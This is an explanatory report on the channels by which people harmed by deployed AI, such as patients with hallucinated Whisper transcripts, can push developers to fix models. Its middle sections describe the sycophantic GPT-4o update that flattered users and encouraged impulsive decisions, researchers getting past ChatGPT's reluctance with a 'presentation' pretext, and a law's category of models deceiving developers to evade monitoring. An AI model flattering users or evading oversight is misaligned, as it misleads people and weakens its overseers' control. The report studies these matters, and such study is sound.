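# How people affected by deployed AI can reach the developers of the underlying models

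## Who is affected by a deployed model, and who stands between them and its developer?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer system that can do many kinds of task, such as answering questions, writing text or turning speech into text. The company that trains it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is the developer. Most people encounter a model inside a product that another organisation, the deployer, has built or bought. Deployers include software firms, banks, hospitals and government offices. An affected person is anyone who bears the consequences of the model's output, whether or not they use the product. Many affected people are non-users who have no account or contract with the developer or the deployer, such as a job applicant whose CV a model has ranked or a patient whose doctor uses a model to write up the visit.

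If the model itself is at fault, a complaint has to travel upstream, to the developer, before anyone can correct the fault at its origin. A channel is any means by which a complaint or pressure can reach the developer, directly or through others, such as a report form, incident database, lawsuit, regulator or large customer. How many people or organizations the complaint must pass through depends first on how the developer released the model.

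### Three forms of release

The chain between an affected person and the developer is shortest when the developer runs the app itself. A person who uses ChatGPT has an account with OpenAI, which runs the model and logs the conversation on its own servers and can replace the model for every user at once. People who don't use the app can still be harmed, for instance when ChatGPT gives someone else false information about them.

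Developers also sell other businesses access to their models. The business deploying the model (the deployer) pays according to use, and its software sends each request to a model on the developer's servers or on those of a cloud host such as Microsoft or Oracle. The deployer decides what instructions the model receives and what the user sees. The user may never learn which model the software uses.

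In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot see how people use the copies and cannot recall them, which makes complaints about this form of release the hardest to pursue.

| Form of release | Who has a contract with the developer | Who holds records of use | Who can change the running model |
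|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | The user | The developer | The developer |
| Paid access | The deployer, or a cloud host that resells the model | The deployer, and often the developer or host for a time | The developer or host; the deployer can switch models |
| Open weights | Nobody, beyond the terms of a public licence | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

The companies that know about a harm therefore tend not to be the ones that can fix it. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers may lack data from deployment, while the app makers who have it may be unable to share it because of privacy rules and competition. They add that without agreed responsibilities, each organisation can blame another. They also found that developers disclose little about what happens after someone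 gives feedback.

### A wrong transcript, followed up the chain

Whisper is a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. In October 2024, the Associated Press investigation *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that Whisper invents text, an error engineers call hallucination. One study had found 187 hallucinations in more than 13,000 short audio clips, and its researchers judged nearly 40% harmful or concerning. In one clip, Whisper made up a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". The model was available in all three forms: inside some versions of ChatGPT, through Microsoft's and Oracle's clouds, and as a free download. Over 30,000 clinicians were transcribing consultations and drafting notes with a tool that Nabla, a French and American company, had built on Whisper.

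Suppose such a tool inserts a sentence that nobody said into a patient's notes. The patient is hypothetical. Burke and Schellmann identified no one whose care a Whisper error had changed, and such people are hard to find because consultations are confidential.

The patient deals only with the clinic and is asked, at most, to sign a consent form. One health network asked Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state legislator, to let it share audio of her child's appointment with vendors including Microsoft's cloud business, and she refused. The clinic holds the finished note, and a doctor there can correct it, but the correction doesn't change the software.

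The clinic in turn has a contract with Nabla, which either holds the audio evidence or has deleted it. At the time of the investigation, Nabla's tool erased the original audio for what the company called data safety reasons. In *How Nabla uses Whisper*, the company's reply to the press coverage, Raison and Humeau explain that clinicians can choose to store a recording, one consultation at a time, if their employer allows it and the patient consents. By default, then, a patient who disputes a sentence in the transcript has only their own memory as evidence. Clinicians can flag errors through a feedback tool in the product, but the company describes no equivalent for patients.

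Nabla can correct its speech model as well as individual notes. It trained that model from Whisper, using 7,000 hours of annotated medical recordings. When doctors reported that the system was getting two newer drug names wrong, Wegovy and Zepbound, the company updated its training data and the errors stopped, according to Nabla's *Raising the bar for AI-powered clinical documentation* (2024). But these users were paying customers, and the fix to Nabla's model did not help anyone else running Whisper.

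Nabla need not deal with OpenAI at all. Whisper's code and weights carry the permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which allow commercial use without negotiation and do not require businesses to report faults to OpenAI. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains", but hospitals used it anyway. Asked about the findings, OpenAI told the AP that it continually studies how to reduce hallucinations and builds feedback into model updates. Even if OpenAI trained a better model, it could not install it in a clinic.

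Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, propose that an organisation take responsibility for the risk tasks where it has enough information or capability to act usefully, or substantially more than others in the chain. For Whisper, this rule divides the work between the clinic and Nabla, which know most about the errors in medical notes, and OpenAI, which is best placed to correct the model that so many others start from. This depends on the clinic and Nabla telling OpenAI about the errors, but the licence doesn't require them to.

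Nabla maintains that its own version is free of the problem. Nabla (2024) ran it on the 187 clips on which Whisper had failed, and human reviewers found no hallucinations in the output. This test is weaker than it sounds, because a model that fails on different clips would also pass. Raison and Humeau also report that hallucination had never come up as a significant issue after 9 million consultations and direct feedback from nearly 10,000 physicians. But the physicians were reviewing notes from memory, usually without a recording, and the patients had no feedback form.

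Two years later, the downloadable model still has the fault. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran the large-v3 version on 42 clips of empty room noise, and it produced words for 61.9% of them. People were still downloading that version about 4.6 million times a month, compared with 568,000 for its nearest open rival. Other developers also train new models on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the hallucinations. Zolkepli argues that this filtering allows the fault to carry over, because the new models are never trained on examples where the correct transcript is blank.

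Outsiders can repair their own copies of a model, but a careless repair can make it miss real speech, and for a patient a missing sentence can be as bad as an invented one. Zolkepli's best retrained version produced text for only 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recognised more spoken phrases than the original. An earlier Malaysian version had been trained to produce no text for noise, but it did so largely by producing less text overall. It recovered 41.1% of the spoken phrases in the test, against 69.8% for large-v3.

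Patients in England have experienced both kinds of error. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, August 2026) describes findings by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, on the 27 transcription tools used in the health service there. One patient was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, after a tool dropped the word "null" from the test result. Another tool recorded an instruction to keep taking Prozac that the doctor had never given. These products may be built on any of several speech models, and a patient cannot tell from an incorrect letter which model produced it. The patients took their concerns to a public body. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) states that the research began after people told their local branches about errors in their records.

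### What can change

A complaint that gets through can have three quite different results.

A **model change** alters the trained model by retraining, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or replacement. In December 2025 OpenAI released a new transcription model that produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in an internal test with background noise and silence, according to Salama (2025) in *Updates for developers building with voice*. A deployer's patients and customers stay with the old model until the deployer changes its code to use the new one. OpenAI's *Migrating from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe*, a guide to a later replacement, shows deployers which lines to change.

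A **product change** alters something around the model, such as a filter, standing instructions or an age limit, without changing the model itself. Nabla's software splits each draft note into single facts and uses a language model to check each fact against the transcript and the patient's file. This can catch a fact that the note-writing step invented. It is less likely to catch a sentence that the speech model invented, because that sentence is already in the transcript and counts as proof.

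An **access change** determines who may use the model. In June 2020, for example, Amazon announced that it would stop police forces from using its face-recognition service for at least a year, without changing the software. Developers more often make such decisions under their usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model.

The distinction matters because companies describe all three as fixing the problem. An access change can quickly end a harm caused by one customer, but it does not correct an error that every customer's software repeats.

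### Five tests of a channel

The same five questions apply to every channel, from a web form to a court:

1. Can the affected person find it?
2. May that person use it, or is it open only to customers, researchers or officials?
3. Must anyone answer?
4. Can whoever receives the complaint change the model, or make the developer change it?
5. Can an outsider check the result?

The patient with the false note runs into trouble at the first of the five questions, because she would have to know that AI software wrote the note, that Nabla supplied the software and that Nabla's model began as Whisper. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) divides the search for redress into four steps: starting the process, choosing an avenue, collecting evidence, and receiving and responding to a decision. A person has to identify the AI system involved just to start.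 None of the five questions covers collecting evidence, the step where the erased recording would hurt her most.

In 2011, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard for states and companies. Under Principle 31, an effective grievance mechanism outside the courts should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and a source of continuous learning. A company's own mechanism should also be based on engagement and dialogue with the people it serves.

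Accessibility only partly covers the first two questions. Principle 31 requires mechanisms to be known to the groups "for whose use they are intended". A developer that intends its complaints form for account holders could meet that standard and still shut out every non-user, so who may use a channel must be asked separately. Predictability, which includes a clear procedure with an indicative time for each stage, corresponds to the duty to answer. Transparency and outcome monitoring correspond to the fifth question.

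The fourth has no real equivalent. The closest is continuous learning, which means using lessons from complaints to prevent future harm. But that works only if whoever hears the complaint can act on the lesson, and in an AI supply chain they often cannot. A clinic could run a complaints office that meets every criterion in Principle 31 and still have no influence over Whisper.

Principle 31 also includes requirements that the five questions leave out, above all fairness to the person complaining. Equity, for example, means reasonable access to the information and advice needed to argue a case. The five questions cover only whether pressure reaches the developer and has an effect there, so a channel might satisfy all five and produce a better model while leaving the patient's own record wrong.

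### Telling whether pressure changed a model

Developers update their models often and for many reasons, so an improvement that follows a complaint may have had nothing to do with it. The best-known attempt to determine whether complaints lead to improvements concerns commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph.

The Gender Shades study began with an affected person, Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, who had struggled to get face-detection systems to work on her own face. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, this inspired the master's thesis from which the project grew. In May 2017 she tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, on portraits of parliamentarians balanced by gender and skin type. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. The companies received the results,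 without company names, in December 2017, and the study came out with the names included in February 2018.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They ran the same portraits through the three named products and two that the first audit had not covered, from Amazon and the smaller company Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

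| Company | Named in first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, Aug 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, Aug 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | no test | 8.7% | no test | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | no test | 6.6% | no test | 22.5 points |

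All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months, and error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

The design addresses several doubts about the improvement. Outsiders measured it on the same images both times, so the finding does not depend on the companies' word. That mattered with IBM, which had published an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, counting only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. The re-test found 16.97%. The companies probably did not simply train on the test, because they had not received the portraits, although the published study gave enough detail for someone to rebuild it. The results for Amazon and Kairos show that the industry as a whole had not solved the problem by August 2018.

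These numbers do not show how much of the improvement came from the audit. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The auditors picked the companies partly for their market position and did not assign them to groups at random. Kairos had also responded publicly to Gender Shades, so the publicity had reached it too. With three companies in one group and two in the other, ordinary differences between firms could explain a good deal of the result. The strongest evidence of a link is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. Even so, it is unclear whether they were responding to the private warning, the press coverage or the fear of falling behind a named competitor.

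The test also covered only one task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 face-recognition programs on another task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white faces, depending on the program.

Outsiders have much less evidence to go on with Whisper. OpenAI released an improved transcription model fourteen months after the AP investigation, but the 90% figure comes from OpenAI's own test. Salama presents the release as a response to common difficulties in building voice products and doesn't mention patients or the press. The AP's reporting may have hastened the release, or OpenAI may have been working on it anyway to please paying customers. Zolkepli has since published a benchmark of 11,852 clips that anyone can run on the old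 and new models. It would show whether the new models invent less text, but not what led to the improvement.

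## What happens to a complaint sent straight to the developer?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all run chatbots and accept complaints about them directly. Depending on the company, a person can press a thumbs-down button, choose "report" from a menu, fill in a web form or write to a support address. Most of these channels serve people who have the offending answer on their own screen, and few come with a promise of a reply.

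### Buttons, forms and addresses

Users can complain most directly through the thumbs-down button under each answer. In ChatGPT, OpenAI lets users press thumbs down, choose "Safety or Legal concern" from a list and describe the problem. Users must sign in to rate an answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot, or report a problem with it, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. People with school accounts can rate answers but cannot add a comment. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, people who think an answer from its chatbot, Claude, is inaccurate, biased or harmful can press thumbs down or email a safety address. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXSI, offers users of its chatbot, Grok, a "Report Issue" button and a support address, according to its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). Meta has a form for reporting a source or link that its assistant relied on.

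Someone who doesn't use the app will usually need a web form. People can use OpenAI's *Report Content* form to report illegal content and breaches of the company's policies. A person who receives a link to somebody else's ChatGPT conversation can report it without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* In *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, Anthropic invites any "user or member of the public" to report content that another user has shared or that Claude has produced for them.

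These forms work best for content that has a web address. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to summarise a tenant's references, and the summary includes a false claim that the tenant missed a rent payment. The conversation is private, so the tenant has no link to paste into a form and may never learn that the conversation took place.

People may also not know which company's form to use. Anthropic's usage policy requires deployers to tell people when AI has contributed to certain high-stakes advice or decisions about them, such as those on medical treatment or credit, but it doesn't require deployers to name Anthropic or Claude. Someone refused a loan could therefore learn that AI was involved without finding out which developer to complain to.

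Removal requests have the clearest terms. People without an xAI account can report intimate images made or shared without consent, provided they are the person shown or may act for that person. In *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), xAI promises to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to tell the sender the outcome. It published these terms in May 2026, the same month that a US law, the Take It Down Act, began to require platforms to run a removal process. Before the deadline, Gizmodo reported in *Here's When Elon Musk Will Finally Have to Reckon* that neither xAI nor the social network X had a formal system for such requests. The timing suggests that the law led xAI to create the process. However, removing an image doesn't stop Grok from generating another, because that depends on its filters and training.

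Other removal routes have conditions that can deter people. Meta lets parents request the removal of images of a child under 13 from its AI apps, but teenagers aged 13 to 17 must generally make the request themselves. If someone uses the form in OpenAI's *Copyright disputes*, the company may give their name and email address to the person who posted the material. Data-protection law governs requests to correct or erase personal data, and these can end up before a regulator.

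| Entrance | Who may use it | Reply promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: thumbs down in ChatGPT | Someone viewing the answer | None mentioned |
| OpenAI: content report form | Anyone who can describe the content | Acknowledgement of the report |
| Google: Gemini ratings and problem reports | Signed-in users | None mentioned |
| Anthropic: report form and safety address | Users and the public | None mentioned |
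| SpaceXSI: Grok "Report Issue" and support address | Users; anyone can send an email | None mentioned |
| xAI: intimate-image form | The person shown or their representative, with or without an account | Removal within 48 hours and notice of the outcome |

### Who hears back

OpenAI acknowledges a content report but does not promise to tell the sender what it decided. If it takes action, it notifies the content's owner, who may therefore learn more about the outcome than the person who complained.

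*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of whether OpenAI answers complaints. Researchers set up a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used it for two conversations in September 2025, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. They sometimes overcame ChatGPT's reluctance to answer by saying the material was for a presentation. The answers included fictional suicide notes and plans for very low-calorie diets. The researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers separately through OpenAI's web form, then monitored the girl's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI replied once, after seven days, without indicating which report it was answering or what it would do.

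All 20 reports came from one account on one day, so the result is a poor guide to OpenAI's usual response rate. CCDH also counted replies and could not see whether OpenAI had acted without writing back. A real teenager who filled in the form would also have been unable to tell whether the report was under review or had never been opened.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires online services that host content to confirm that they have received a report of illegal content and to tell the sender what they decided, but much harmful chatbot output is legal. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* says the company aims to answer users' queries in a "timely and proportionate manner". The company's official contact point for EU users is an AI chat window, with a telephone number as an alternative. ChatGPT's search feature alone averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the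 six months to September 2026, so the number of possible complainants is very large. The European Commission has decided to put ChatGPT under the Act's stricter rules for very large search engines (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026).

When OpenAI upholds a report, it usually acts on the content or the account. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 lists possible measures, including closing an account, disabling a link to a shared conversation, blocking a search result and removing a customised version of ChatGPT from the company's store. In the terms used here, these are access changes and product changes. If reviewers find no violation, they close the report, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. OpenAI adds that its Model Quality team may respond to reports by applying filters that keep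 ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources, which is also a product change and, like the other measures, does not retrain the model.

### How a rating becomes training

Ratings can change the model itself. Their route into training has several steps, and an individual complaint loses its identity along the way.

The developer first collects many ratings as preference data. One record may hold a prompt, an answer and a thumbs up or down. Another may hold two answers to the same prompt and show which one a person preferred.

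The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements. It takes in a prompt and an answer and produces a score, *r*. In the standard method for comparing two answers, A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A one-point lead makes it 73%, and a two-point lead makes it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. A developer that has only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers can use the same curve to predict the chance of a thumbs-up from an answer's score.

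Finally, the developer uses the scores to train the chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage, called reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Training changes the model's parameters, so it also affects answers to people who never rated anything.

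Besides user approval, OpenAI scores answers for correctness, helpfulness, safety and fit with its Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal can decide which answer scores highest. In the table's invented example, someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main score stands for all the signals other than user approval.

| Answer | Main score | Predicted user approval | Total, weighted 90% to 10% | Total, weighted 60% to 40% |
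|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Each answer's scores stay the same throughout. Training favours the candid answer when user approval counts for 10% of the total, and the flattering one when it counts for 40%.

When a user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google collects the conversation along with the rating. Its trained staff review feedback, and it keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. These terms matter to anyone complaining about an answer that involves their health or family.

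Ratings from people who use a model through a deployer often do not reach this process. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or from software that uses its models through paid access. A thumbs-down in such software goes to whoever built the button, as clinicians' error reports go to Nabla. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company also excludes business data by default, but it may train on conversations that business users rate, which it stores for up to five years. Organisations on its team or enterprise plans can switch off the rating button for all their members.

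### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI gave ratings more influence over GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the resulting update within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published an unusually detailed post-mortem on 2 May.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published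 no comparison with the ratings signal removed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test that gave the new model to a small share of users. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

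The A/B test was a weak check for this fault. It measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which answers users preferred, so the agreeableness that the new training signal had encouraged was likely to raise the model's score.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see from early use and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its standing instructions, a product change that reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, a model change that took about 24 hours. OpenAI could move that fast because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version.

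User feedback therefore helped first to cause the fault and then to reveal it. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how an answer seems when the user reads it. If the advice turns out badly a month later, the user is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

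Ratings also don't include feedback from the people an answer is about. The landlord who receives a clear, confident summary of the tenant's references may well press thumbs up, giving the reward model one more example of a good answer, but the tenant who loses the flat because of the summary cannot rate it. A separate signal for correctness might penalise the summary, but only if that signal can detect that the claim of a missed payment is false.

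After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to let some users try new models early and send direct feedback. These measures could catch more sycophancy, and staff could write tests that represent the interests of non-users, but none of the measures lets non-users report anything themselves.

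### When users and performers protest in public

Three months later, on 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users demanded the old model back. Many complained on Reddit and other social media that GPT-5 was colder, and some described losing a companion. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it.

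This was an access change, since OpenAI only made an existing model available again. The link between protest and result is much clearer than for Gender Shades, because Altman announced the reversal in response to the complaints. But OpenAI could still end the concession when it chose, and it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that is probably still hundreds of thousands of people.

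People who had never used the product won changes to Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The company released a new version with a social app on 30 September 2025. Videos were supposed to show living people only with their consent, but the rule did not cover historical figures, and users soon made videos of dead celebrities. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. On 16 October OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. announced that the company had paused videos of King after users made disrespectful ones. OpenAI also said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask it to keep those figures' likenesses out of Sora.

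The consent rule had also failed for some living people. Sora had reproduced the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness without his consent, and he complained to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October he, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. This suggests a product change, such as better filters, but OpenAI did not describe the technical work.

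Both changes came within three weeks of the launch, much faster than most people who complain can expect. The people who obtained them had the support of a famous name, an estate or a union, and the videos they objected to were circulating in public. A private person whose face appears in a video can fill in a report form but can't count on the developer to issue a joint statement with them.

### One report for several developers

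Some faults occur in several companies' models. A phrase that makes one chatbot ignore its safety rules will often work on others, but a person who reports it to OpenAI has not told Google or Anthropic. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) examines how well existing reporting systems deal with this and presents a tool built to improve on them.

The paper compares 12 systems run by developers, security bodies and databases of AI failures. Several of the forms are for security researchers, who may qualify for payment under a bug bounty. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. The total number of fields ranges from 7 on OpenAI's security form to 53 on the form of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The table shows the four developer forms, MITRE's form and the new tool.

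| System | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields | Arrangements for sharing or coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI content form | No | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI security form | No | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| Google AI security form | No | 8–9 | 10–12 | Yes |
| Anthropic security form | Yes | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | No | 15 | 53 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Yes | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

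OpenAI's content form, the one CCDH tested, is the only developer form of the four meant for the general public. It is also the only one of the 12 systems that offers no anonymity, no route to public disclosure and no coordination with other organisations. Eight of the 12 have some arrangement for coordination, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when those competitors' models could have the same flaw.

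The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including nine people from AI companies, 14 academics and six people who run incident or risk databases. Security researchers tried early versions of the tool by reporting real flaws they had found. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes existed, so the public is unlikely to know them better. No patients' group, consumer association or trade union appears among the organisations consulted.

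People who send reports asked for a short form, but the developers who receive them wanted to know the model, its version, the product through which the person had reached it and where the fault occurred, because the same model may behave differently in different products. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name, which a patient with an incorrect letter from an AI scribe could not supply.

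FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both sides with a form that adapts to the answers. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material is a crime in many places, so if the sender answers yes to the last question, the form gives advice on contacting the authorities and doesn't accept a submission. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which further questions appear. The sender must fill in six fields and may fill in up to 30.

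The software then turns the answers into a structured file that other software can read. It uses the name of the affected model to suggest recipients, such as the developer, a security agency and an incident database. The sender can change this list and send one report to everyone on it, or download the file and send it privately. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), a researcher warning a dozen organisations separately could need a day or more to complete their forms.

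When the team released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it. Several developers had helped shape the design, but receiving a well-structured report does not make a developer any more obliged to repair the model. No study has yet measured whether the tool leads to more repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether people report more flaws with the tool or whether it helps recipients sort and coordinate reports. They also leave for later work the flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning or shared training data, as an error in Whisper can pass into the medical software built on it.

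## Do incident databases and official reporting schemes reach the developer?

A person who hears nothing from the developer can report the harm elsewhere. Non-profit groups and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keep public databases of AI incidents, and California runs a portal where anyone can report the most serious kinds to the state. Several laws also require companies to report incidents to the authorities. An incident is an event where an AI system contributed to actual harm, though some definitions include near misses. A scheme's definition largely determines whose complaints it can take.

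### Public databases

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions behind the main databases. The AI Incident Database has the widest definition. It accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system, so nobody has to prove the harm first. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also includes events that could have caused harm, but only if they have become public. The OECD's monitor counts only harm that has happened, such as an injury, a breach of someone's legal rights or damage to property.

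The OECD finds its incidents by scanning the news. The other two databases accept submissions from anyone, and the AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more. Even so, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the entries are typically news events. When the paper was written, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was number 1,075, about police in New Orleans using face-recognition software that the city had banned. The entry records what the police did with the software and doesn't describe an error that its maker could correct.

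A count of about a thousand is also a poor measure of how often models fail. One news investigation can cover errors in many transcripts or decisions. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether harm that one model does through many separate products counts as one incident or many.

Developers can read these databases like anyone else, but the people who run the databases cannot make a developer reply or repair a model. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that better databases put outside pressure on companies to keep their standards high. This is plausible but hard to test, because the press has usually covered an incident before it enters a database, so any repair may be a response to the coverage. The tenant whose landlord received a false summary has no news story to submit, but could still submit an account of what happened.

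### What companies must report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting a "serious incident" to national authorities. A company has two days if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone has died, and 15 days in other cases. The definition is fairly broad and includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, whether the AI system led to them directly or indirectly.

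The reporting duty is narrower than the definition because it falls only on providers of "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits, but not most general chatbots. The provider is the company that puts the finished system on the market, which may be a software firm that rents its model from OpenAI or Google. In that case, the software firm reports to a regulator, and the model's developer may not see the report.

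American state laws are aimed at the developers themselves. California's SB 53, whose text is the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), applies to "frontier" developers, meaning those that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations or have begun to. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

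1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

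"Catastrophic risk" means a risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

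*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report one. Both laws take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

The table tests three ordinary harms against these definitions.

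| Harm | AI Incident Database | EU "serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" in the three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime | Fits | Fits if it breaches EU law on fundamental rights | Does not fit |
| Someone dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot | Fits | Fits if the chatbot directly or indirectly led to the death | Probably does not fit |
| AI software wrongly denies people benefits | Fits | Fits if it breaches EU law on fundamental rights | Does not fit |

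The false accusation causes no physical injury, and a chatbot that makes a mistake about a stranger is not deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The denial of benefits would not qualify even if a state agency's software wrongly withheld $2 billion. That loss would pass the financial threshold, but it would not result from a weapon, an unsupervised crime or a model evading control.

The suicide comes closest to qualifying, because someone has died. But one death is far short of 50, and 60 deaths after 60 separate conversations would probably not count as a single incident, so the family would have to argue that the developer had lost control of the model. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, and a developer could answer that the chatbot was running normally on its servers and that staff could have switched it off at any time.

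### The break-in at Hugging Face

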